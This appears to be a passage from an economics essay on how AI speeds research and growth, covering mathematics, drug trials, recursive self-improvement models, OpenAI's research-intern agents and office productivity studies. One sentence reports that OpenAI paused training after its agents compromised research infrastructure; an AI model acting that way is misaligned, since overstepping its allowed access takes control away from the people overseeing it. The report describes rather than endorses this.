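The extra growth disappears, leaving the economy about a third larger than it would otherwise have been. This is much more than the direct savings from assistant work, but Aghion and Bunel expected a permanent rise in the growth rate from AI that helps people find ideas. For that to happen, either ideas must get harder to find more slowly than in this example, if at all, or AI must keep improving and taking over more tasks. Doing research on AI is one way it might keep improving.

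### Whether AI will change how research is done

Jones's model keeps the list of research tasks fixed and varies who does each one. Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Science in the Age of Algorithms*, expect a larger change, in which algorithms "reorganize" science. Parts of research that now happen in a scientist's head, such as having an idea or sensing which theories matter, would become formal procedures. They expect the greatest effect in what they call the "patchwork sciences", including economics, biology, medicine and psychology. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), commenting on this work in *Abduction, Judgment, and Algorithms*, contrast it with the more usual view of AI as a powerful new tool like the telescope.

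If Mullainathan and Rambachan are right, a calculation that assumes a fixed set of tasks could give far too low an estimate. For example, biologists used to find the shapes of proteins by laboratory experiment, which could take months or years for one protein. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, made many of these experiments unnecessary by predicting the shapes computationally. A fixed list would have counted this work as a physical task that AI couldn't do.

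Jones, again following Hall, notes that new tools may also create new tasks for people. For example, an economist who can get a thousand analyses in a morning has to decide which of them are meaningful.

Automated assistance might also change which projects researchers attempt. Jones calls the growing amount that a scientist has to learn the "burden of knowledge". In a study he wrote with Ryan Hill and others, papers did worse the further their authors moved from their previous work, and this penalty grew between the 1970s and the 2010s. An assistant trained on the literature of every field could reduce this penalty, but researchers are worst at spotting AI mistakes in subjects they don't know.

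Some social scientists expect AI to lead to better research rather than more of it. *Why AI Makes This 'The Most Exciting Time'* (Than, 2026) reports that most speakers at a Stanford workshop in April 2026 thought AI would raise both the quality and the ambition of research. In Jones's model, a more ambitious study that takes as long as the old kind can still count as faster progress if it improves the outcome more. For now, these improvements are mainly an expectation. The idea that AI will reorganise research is a good reason to treat Jones's limits as provisional, but it doesn't provide better estimates of them.

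### Mathematics, where nearly all the work is cognitive

Jones expects AI to help most in fields that need no laboratory, such as pure mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results on open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

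OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them, or around 9%. It claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The model did the central work of a mathematician, which goes well beyond research assistance. Some mathematicians suspect that the model also chose some of the questions.

Checking the manuscripts has taken much longer than writing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on the same construction. The company also revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*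 (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but worries about the rest of the proofs, some of which may contain serious errors.

Part of the checking can also be automated. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI said its model took about 17 hours to formalise and verify its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. But formal proofs can be very long. Epoch AI describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised.

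A proof can pass a computer's check without proving what people think it proves. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes solution doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes the code solves the problem, so the mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the solution. A later dispute concerns OpenAI's October announcement that it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics. After the Lean code was released, the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objected that the code establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official statement of the prize problem excludes.

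Someone also has to notice which results matter. On 24 November OpenAI published a paper about how quickly computers can multiply large tables of numbers. Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, found another result inside the proof, about the minimum size of a circuit that can tell whether a list contains duplicates. Researchers had been stuck on this kind of problem since the early 1970s. OpenAI hadn't presented the result as a discovery, and Zamir doesn't know whether anyone at the company had noticed it, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. In early December the result still needed independent confirmation. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that Zamir thinks it may matter more than the paper's main theorem.

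The new bottleneck is the time of people who can read and understand the proofs. Having two specialists spend a month on each of the 372 groups of results would take 62 person-years, compared with about 1,100 hours of computing time.

Even so, mathematics is a plausible candidate for a tenfold rise in the pace of discovery. If checking and understanding made up 30% of mathematicians' work, and AI did everything else instantly, progress could be up to 25 times as fast under Jones's formula with *θ* at −1. The answer also depends on what counts as progress. Mathematicians can rely on a computer check to know whether a statement is true, once they have confirmed that the check concerns the right statement. But to understand why it is true, they still have to read the proof, and many found OpenAI's papers almost impossible to follow.

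### Drug development, where trials set the pace

To develop a new cancer drug, researchers have to identify a harmful mutation, work out what the affected protein does, and find a compound that blocks it without causing serious side effects. They then test the compound in cells, animals and finally people. AlphaFold helps with one early step, and Jones doesn't expect it to make discovering cancer drugs anywhere near ten times faster.

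Suppose the laboratory work on a drug takes four years and the human trials take eight. If AI did all the laboratory work in an afternoon, the drug would arrive after eight years instead of twelve, or 1.5 times as fast. Automated assistance could also shorten the trials a little by handling paperwork, scheduling patients and cleaning the data. But a trial that measures five-year survival has to last at least five years.

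Jones's formula leads to a similar conclusion. In a field where half of the non-labour budget pays for things AI can't improve, such as laboratory equipment and materials, the highest possible speedup from automating a quarter of human tasks falls from 4 times to 2.25 times.

AI could do more by choosing better drugs to test. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If better predictions raised this to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, even if each trial took just as long. This gain would depend more on scientific judgement than on assistant work.

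Because fields differ so much, a large speedup in one may speed up the economy much less. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck": slow tasks hold back each field, and slow fields hold back overall growth through Baumol's cost disease. A tenfold speedup for the whole economy would require AI to take over most research tasks across many fields, including many that need laboratories, patients or building sites.

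## AI that does research on AI

Unlike drug development and many other fields, AI research has few slow steps in laboratories or with patients, because most of the work is writing code, running experiments on computers and studying the results. It is also unusual because its product can do some of the research. If AI assistants speed up AI research, the field may sooner produce AI that can do tasks the assistants can't, such as choosing what to study or wiring a house. Automating assistant work could then lead to transformative AI indirectly, even though it falls well short of most thresholds by itself.

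Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how AI help with coding grew at the company. Staff wrote their code themselves until 2023, then began asking chatbots for short pieces of code to copy into their files. From 2025, AI agents could write and edit whole files.

AI improving AI is usually called "recursive self-improvement", but people use the term for very different things. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, compare the definitions in a research note, METR (2026). Some people use the term for any feedback from AI to the development of better AI. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself with no human help. The first kind is already happening at AI companies, but how strong the feedback is remains an open question.

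### The condition for a self-sustaining loop

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask under what conditions AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration". They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model as capable as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of about 700.

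Two forces work against each other. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which adds to the research effort, but each further improvement is usually harder to find. The loop sustains itself if:

*return to research × effort gained from better AI × AI gained from better algorithms > 1*

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The return to research is the percentage growth in efficiency for each 1% of growth in research effort, so it already accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

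If the return to research is 1, the second doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the first. A laboratory can keep up its pace only if the AI from the first doubling also doubles the laboratory's research effort. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year and the laboratory adds no staff or computers.

| Each doubling of efficiency multiplies research effort by | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
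|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 months | 16 months | 21 months | 28 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2.5 | 12 months | 10 months | 8 months | 6 months |

AI helps with the research in all three rows, but progress speeds up only in the last.

### Estimates of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate two of the three terms. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so the loop would sustain itself if each additional point raised research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made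 its research at least 15% more productive.

The best available estimate is that each point raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency multiplies research effort by about 1.5, as shown in the first row of the table.

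Even 9% is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4% per point. Research effort also depends on the computers that run experiments, as well as engineers' time. If people account for a third of research spending, making them four times as productive multiplies total effort by about 1.6, or 3% per point.

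The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and a higher estimate implies a higher return to research. If research effort triples each year under every estimate, the threshold changes as follows.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
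| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest growth estimate and the fourfold productivity gain, the loop would already sustain itself. This is unlikely because it takes the most favourable figure for both inputs, but the current data can't rule it out. The METR note calls the calibration "very loose" and doesn't exclude a long and rapid acceleration.

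Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect of each point to grow. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

Research budgets offer another way to estimate the missing term. Older studies imply that one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30% more copies of the same AI. Multiplying this by the share of the research budget spent on running AI gives the effect on total research effort. If a point is worth 30% more copies, that share would have to reach about half for the loop to sustain itself, while if it is worth 15%, even the whole budget would fall slightly short. No laboratory publishes this share. OpenAI has disclosed only that the fraction of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, so that fraction can't have been above 1% at the start.

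A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress, because laboratories keep adding staff and computers. In a simple version of the model where training runs stay the same size, 9% a point would eventually make algorithmic progress about 2.3 times as fast as without the loop, and 3% a point would make it 1.2 times as fast.

### Limits from computing power, experiments and data

AI research has bottlenecks, much as other fields do in Benjamin Jones's model. An AI system can propose a thousand experiments in a morning, but each one needs computer chips to run. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its products. It is still unclear whether clever choices can make up for having fewer chips, and the one study that Cunningham and colleagues cite on the question was inconclusive.

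Better algorithms may also be useless without larger training runs. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability equals the size of the training run multiplied by the smaller of that size and algorithmic efficiency. If size and efficiency are both 10, capability is 100, and doubling efficiency leaves it at 100 until the developer can afford a larger run. Real progress depends less strictly on scale, but past improvements have helped most at large scale.

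Some accelerations would be short. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage came to need no computing power at all, total efficiency would only double. Other improvements also have limits. For example, software that already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip can at most double that performance. Progress might therefore come in spurts, each ending when the easy gains run out.

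Data could also be a limit. Better training data may account for much of what looks like algorithmic progress, and some of the gains, such as those from filtering web text, come only once. AI might help produce other kinds of training data, including practice tasks that a computer can grade.

AI companies can partly overcome these limits with money. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, but that growth depends on electricity, capital and public consent. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

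Companies may also slow down for safety reasons. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after its agents compromised research infrastructure. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

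### From better AI to faster economic growth

Faster progress in AI research doesn't guarantee faster economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help with other valuable work. AI can keep improving AI with only the narrow kind, and this progress would probably be fastest on tasks a computer can check easily, such as coding and mathematics. The result might be an AI that is excellent at optimising software but still makes mistakes when booking appointments.

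In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study the case where AI is useful throughout the economy. They combine a technological loop, in which progress in one research field helps the others, with an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. "Explosive" here means that the growth rate keeps rising, whereas Davidson earlier used a threshold of 30% a year.

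Davidson, Halperin and colleagues estimate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating just 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and that automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Office support workers earn about 8.4% of US wages. If their tasks made up the same share of work in every sector, including AI research and chip design, automating them would roughly double long-run growth on these assumptions.

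This is far more than the one-time gain from saving office workers' wages, because in the model AI is a kind of worker that the economy can keep buying with its extra output. These AI workers also do research, which makes later ones better or cheaper. Chip research matters most, since automating a task there contributes about ten times as much toward explosive growth as automating a task in producing ordinary goods and services.

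The 13% figure leaves out bottlenecks because it assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 1, whereas Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. With strong bottlenecks, each additional AI worker would help less. Explosive growth would then require AI to keep taking over new tasks quickly, so automating only scheduling, filing and data cleaning wouldn't be enough.

Timing is uncertain even without bottlenecks. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere sends output to infinity within six years. But an economy only just past the threshold might grow for many decades before anything similar happened. One of the four economists, Anton Korinek, now works at the Anthropic Institute, but he did this research before joining.

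### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set two targets for automating research. The company would have an AI assistant working at the level of an intern by September 2026, and a more capable system, able to work as a researcher, by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had met the first target. It defines an intern-level assistant as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is close to the job of an economist's research assistant, except that the subject is AI.

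OpenAI supports the claim with several measurements of its own:

- *Spending.* By mid-August the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The top tenth used more than $7,000 worth.
- *Running time.* The research organisation ran agents for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.
- *Experiments.* The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since records began in January 2025.
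- *Success.* Between January and July, agents generally succeeded more often at the tasks researchers gave them, including longer ones.

The first three figures mainly show how much OpenAI uses its agents. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, the 3.1 workdays measure the work handed to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea still adds a full workday. Spending per researcher rose steeply in late July, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) guesses that staff got access to GPT-6 Astra then. Growth in OpenAI's computing power may also partly explain the extra experiments.

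Success rates are more informative, but agents still need a lot of help. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This is consistent with OpenAI's definition, which includes human direction. However, a task of a few days is several times longer than these, and agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. Another AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and the figures leave out cases it was uncertain about.

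One of the more convincing signs that AI is helping OpenAI's researchers is that they now post fewer requests for technical support in one of the main internal channels. The company knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over those requests. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments also saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them to focus on other improvements.

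### What separates the intern from the researcher

The intern receives a task that somebody has already defined, while a researcher has to find a question worth asking, decide what evidence would answer it, and notice when an approach has failed. Heaven (2026) reports in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that the 2028 target is a system of many agents that could work indefinitely. Pachocki calls it "a whole research lab in a data center".

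Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested these harder skills in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of AI use and access to powerful chips. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

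The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their supervisors had to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Most of the twelve collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

Both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas similar to the human authors', but they tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up the ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents left more than half of their AI budget unspent.

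The agents also responded poorly to criticism. Their own automated reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when a researcher might have started again with better data.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and also had preferred answers of their own to the questions. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems, so the result doesn't depend on a single model. GPT-6 Astra came out later and may do better. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much of the progress in AI depends on open-ended research. If most of it comes from repeatedly improving a score that a computer can check, agents could speed up progress without learning to write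 a good paper.

Epoch AI's task list for AI research divides the work into six phases. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by this list, and the two agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test attempted most of the same work.

| Phase | Examples | What agents did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choose projects, divide up resources | Little at OpenAI, where people set the priorities; poor choices in the outside test |
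| Design | Develop research ideas, plan the engineering | Sensible first ideas, but weak experiments |
| Build | Write code, prepare datasets | The largest use at OpenAI in January, and growing; working code but badly chosen data in the outside test |
| Run | Train and test models, manage hardware | Growing use at OpenAI; few problems in the outside test |
| Analyse | Interpret experiments | Careful checks of statistics, but conclusions that went beyond the evidence |
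| Communicate | Report findings, give feedback | Complete papers that experts found hard to follow |

Building and running are the best-covered parts of the work, as they were for the economist's assistant. OpenAI measures the agents' work by how much text they produce, so its data probably understate their part in deciding. A decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while the project's code takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI reports that people still choose which ideas to pursue and judge the results.

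There is some evidence that AI is improving at these decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of choices made during AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. Choosing a good next step in a project whose direction is already set is still easier than directing a project for months.

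### Whether the loop has started

Anthropic's index of AI-led research suggests that who does the work is changing rapidly. Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the figures need an outside check. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of development, which is what we would expect if the remaining human tasks and the supply of chips were limiting research.

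Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks recursive self-improvement is starting across the industry. The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the level has risen but the rate has not. They disagree more about what comes next than about the current facts. They could both be right about those facts, because AI can take over a growing share of research before the overall pace changes much.

The pace of AI progress alone cannot show whether each improvement is leading to a larger one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI development with a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of AI if the number is above 1, and the effects fade if it is below 1. If the number is 0.5, an initial gain of 10 points brings another 5, then 2.5, and about 20 in total. Progress can be fast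 while the number is below 1 if researchers are productive for other reasons. It can also look ordinary for a while after the number passes 1, because the first extra gains are small.

The evidence so far fits a feedback loop that exists but is too weak to sustain itself. The 9% estimate is below the main 15% threshold and is probably generous, and agents still fail at the parts of research that become more important once the coding is done. But the case against acceleration gets weaker if each new model helps researchers more than the last. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Forecasters in an August 2025 METR study were more cautious about a related question. The median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines more chips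 with better algorithms, would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster 8%.

An experiment inside a laboratory would give a better answer than these forecasts. Managers could randomly assign similar research teams to an older or a newer model, give them the same number of chips, and compare their progress. The effect of a one-point difference in ECI would be hard to detect, but a gap of several points might show whether the newer model's advantage is closer to 3% or 15% per point.

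## What automated office assistance has changed so far

Economists have compared ordinary office workers who have an AI tool with colleagues who don't. Those with the tool usually benefit, but the effects on finished products, company earnings and the number of jobs are much smaller.

### Gains for individual workers

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond did the best-known early study at a software company that gave its customer-support staff an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies while a person dealt with the customer, so it helped staff do their work but automated little of it. The study covered 5,179 people, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on generative AI. Staff with the assistant resolved about 14% more problems an hour. The newest and least skilled gained about 34%, while the most experienced hardly benefited,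 probably because the tool taught people what the best staff already did.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a newer experiment at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, with less encouraging results. AI help improved conversations with customers but didn't resolve more of their problems, and it disrupted the work of the best performers.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), by Eleanor Dillon and colleagues, reports the large trial closest to an office assistant's work. For six months, a randomly chosen half of about 7,000 workers had access to an AI tool built into their e-mail, document and meeting software. Regular users spent at least three hours less on e-mail each week, but many people seldom used the tool, and the average saving for everyone who had it was a little over an hour. Time in meetings didn't change significantly. Unlike answering e-mail faster, shortening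 a meeting requires everyone else to agree.

The average time saved was only about 3% of a 40-hour week, while Anthropic estimated a saving of 80% on individual tasks in its records. Both figures can be true because people ask AI for help with only some of their tasks and spend much of the week on others.

### Gains on whole projects

Trials on single tasks can't show whether AI could complete a piece of work that a client would pay for. Two tests come closer, but their results are very different. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges decide whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as a freelancer's. The table combines figures from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) and *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety).

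| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, devised by experts in 44 occupations | 240, which freelancers had sold to clients |
| Main kinds of work | Research, writing, spreadsheets | 3D models, video, architecture, audio |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best AI result | 74% in February 2026 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 15.8% in mid-2026 (Claude Fable 5) |

The Remote Labor Index score has risen quickly from 2.5% at the test's release in October 2025, but it is still far below the GDPval score. The gap seems to come more from the kind of output required than from the length of the projects, since the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Language models are good at producing text, but many freelance projects require them to operate design software and notice visual faults. When a client wanted images of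 a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 produced a convincing picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was a crude, misshapen block.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both make the work tidier than it is in an office. The AI gets all the information it needs at the start and can't ask questions. The Remote Labor Index also excludes projects that required interaction with the client, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Brand and Burnham describe a third test, APEX-Agents, that adds irrelevant files and half-finished projects. Its tasks in banking, consulting and law take experts only two hours, yet the best model scored 30% in February 2026. The clutter explains only part of the gap between scores on APEX-Agents and GDPval, since the two tests are graded differently and APEX-Agents' designers deliberately made its tasks hard for AI.

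GDPval is the better guide to an office assistant's work because its tasks include preparing a price quote and answering an enquiry. But Brand and Burnham don't think a perfect score would mean AI could replace the people who do such jobs. They expect workers to spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking.

Cost is a further obstacle for the freelance projects. Clients originally paid about $600 on average, and the Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 of AI use for each attempt by Fable 5. If every attempt used the full amount, each acceptable project would cost about $950. Someone would also have to pick out the acceptable ones, which AI can't yet do reliably. An automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%.

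### From written code to working software

Software companies show most clearly what happens to a productivity gain inside a firm, because programmers adopted AI agents early and leave detailed records of their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling productivity within a year. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double.

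AI probably caused only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared developers with others in the same months and, in their main estimate, found that AI had multiplied output by 1.46. Two alternative methods gave about 1.14 and 1.18, but neither result was precise enough to rule out no effect by the usual standard. However, these methods may miss gains that build up with practice. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising over the following months.

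The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers weren't simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Pull requests at the company roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the reviewing. Reassuringly, developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, but this measure misses faults that take longer to appear.

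If an AI office assistant drafts twice as many letters, its manager can either spend twice as long reading them or check each one less carefully. Another AI could check the letters, but it might easily approve bad work, as the automated judge in the Remote Labor Index shows.

The company was also an unusually favourable place to use AI, because it did not limit developers' spending on the tools. It still took ten months to reach the target. AI use raised output by about 44% in code projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which was not clearly different from zero. Many offices are probably more like the older projects, since their files and routines have built up over decades.

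*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of the gain reaches the people who use the software. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matches those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

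| Stage of the work | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits, or saved sets of changes | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases rose by only 30%, about a sixth as much. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work needed between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other.

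A simplified calculation of this bottleneck gives coding and the later human work equal weight in the constant-elasticity formula. Under that assumption, a developer who did 2.8 times as much coding would release 1.24 times as much software, and even unlimited coding would raise that to only 1.26 times. Further improvements in coding tools would therefore add almost nothing until AI took over some of the later steps or people had more time for them.

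The gain shrinks again once the software reaches the public. Developers have released more new apps on Apple's and Google's app stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or users may need time to find the good ones. Some of the gain may also be in software that companies build for themselves or sell to other businesses, most of which the study does not cover.

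### Adoption and company earnings

Large companies are adopting AI agents quickly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Companies that are scaling agents mostly do so in a few departments. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of all respondents were scaling them in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 3% in manufacturing.

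The benefit to the companies themselves is less clear. Tinkoff and colleagues say companies are still trying to capture more of the benefits their employees get from using AI individually. Stanford economist Nick Bloom, quoted by Upwork (2026), says most firms in his recent survey of nearly 6,000 executives reported little measurable impact from AI.

The US Census Bureau surveys a broader range of businesses, and the share using AI rose from about 18% to 22% over the eight months to the summer of 2026. The survey counts a small shop and a large bank equally, so the share of employees who work for a firm that uses AI is higher.

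Profits can understate the benefit. If every travel agency gets the same AI assistant, competition may force them to lower their prices, and the gain will go to travellers. But AI use can spread much faster than output grows. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions by American developers on GitHub, while the amount of code they contributed had risen by only 3.6%.

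### Effects on jobs and pay

The clearest evidence of small effects comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in eleven occupations, including office clerks and customer-support staff, and linked their answers to official records. Chatbots saved users an average of about 3% of their working time, close to the saving in Dillon and colleagues' trial. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on pay or recorded hours in any occupation, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 or 2%. But they conducted the surveys in 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could complete many office tasks on their own.

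*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly American payroll records on 3.5 to 5 million employees up to June 2026. It finds a change for young workers but no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had grown by about 4% since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, compared with 6% in the whole sample.

Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mainly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them. The decline was largest in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, and there was no similar pattern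 where they use it to augment their own work.

Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed rising interest rates, which also discourage hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test this and other explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed and adjusting for other differences between them.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
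|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, not clearly different from zero |

Interest rates therefore explain almost none of the gap. Remote work also explains little, especially for receptionists and file clerks, who mostly work on site. Even among occupations that people can't do from home, young workers fared worse in the more exposed ones.

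Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Graduates who lost teaching time during the pandemic may have been less attractive to employers. But if AI is best at what people learn in school, it should have the most effect in occupations with many graduates, and adjusting for education would wrongly remove some of that effect. The pandemic is another complication because exposed occupations boomed in 2020 and then declined. But by late 2022 they had returned to roughly their earlier position, and young people's employment in them kept falling relative to other jobs for more than three years.

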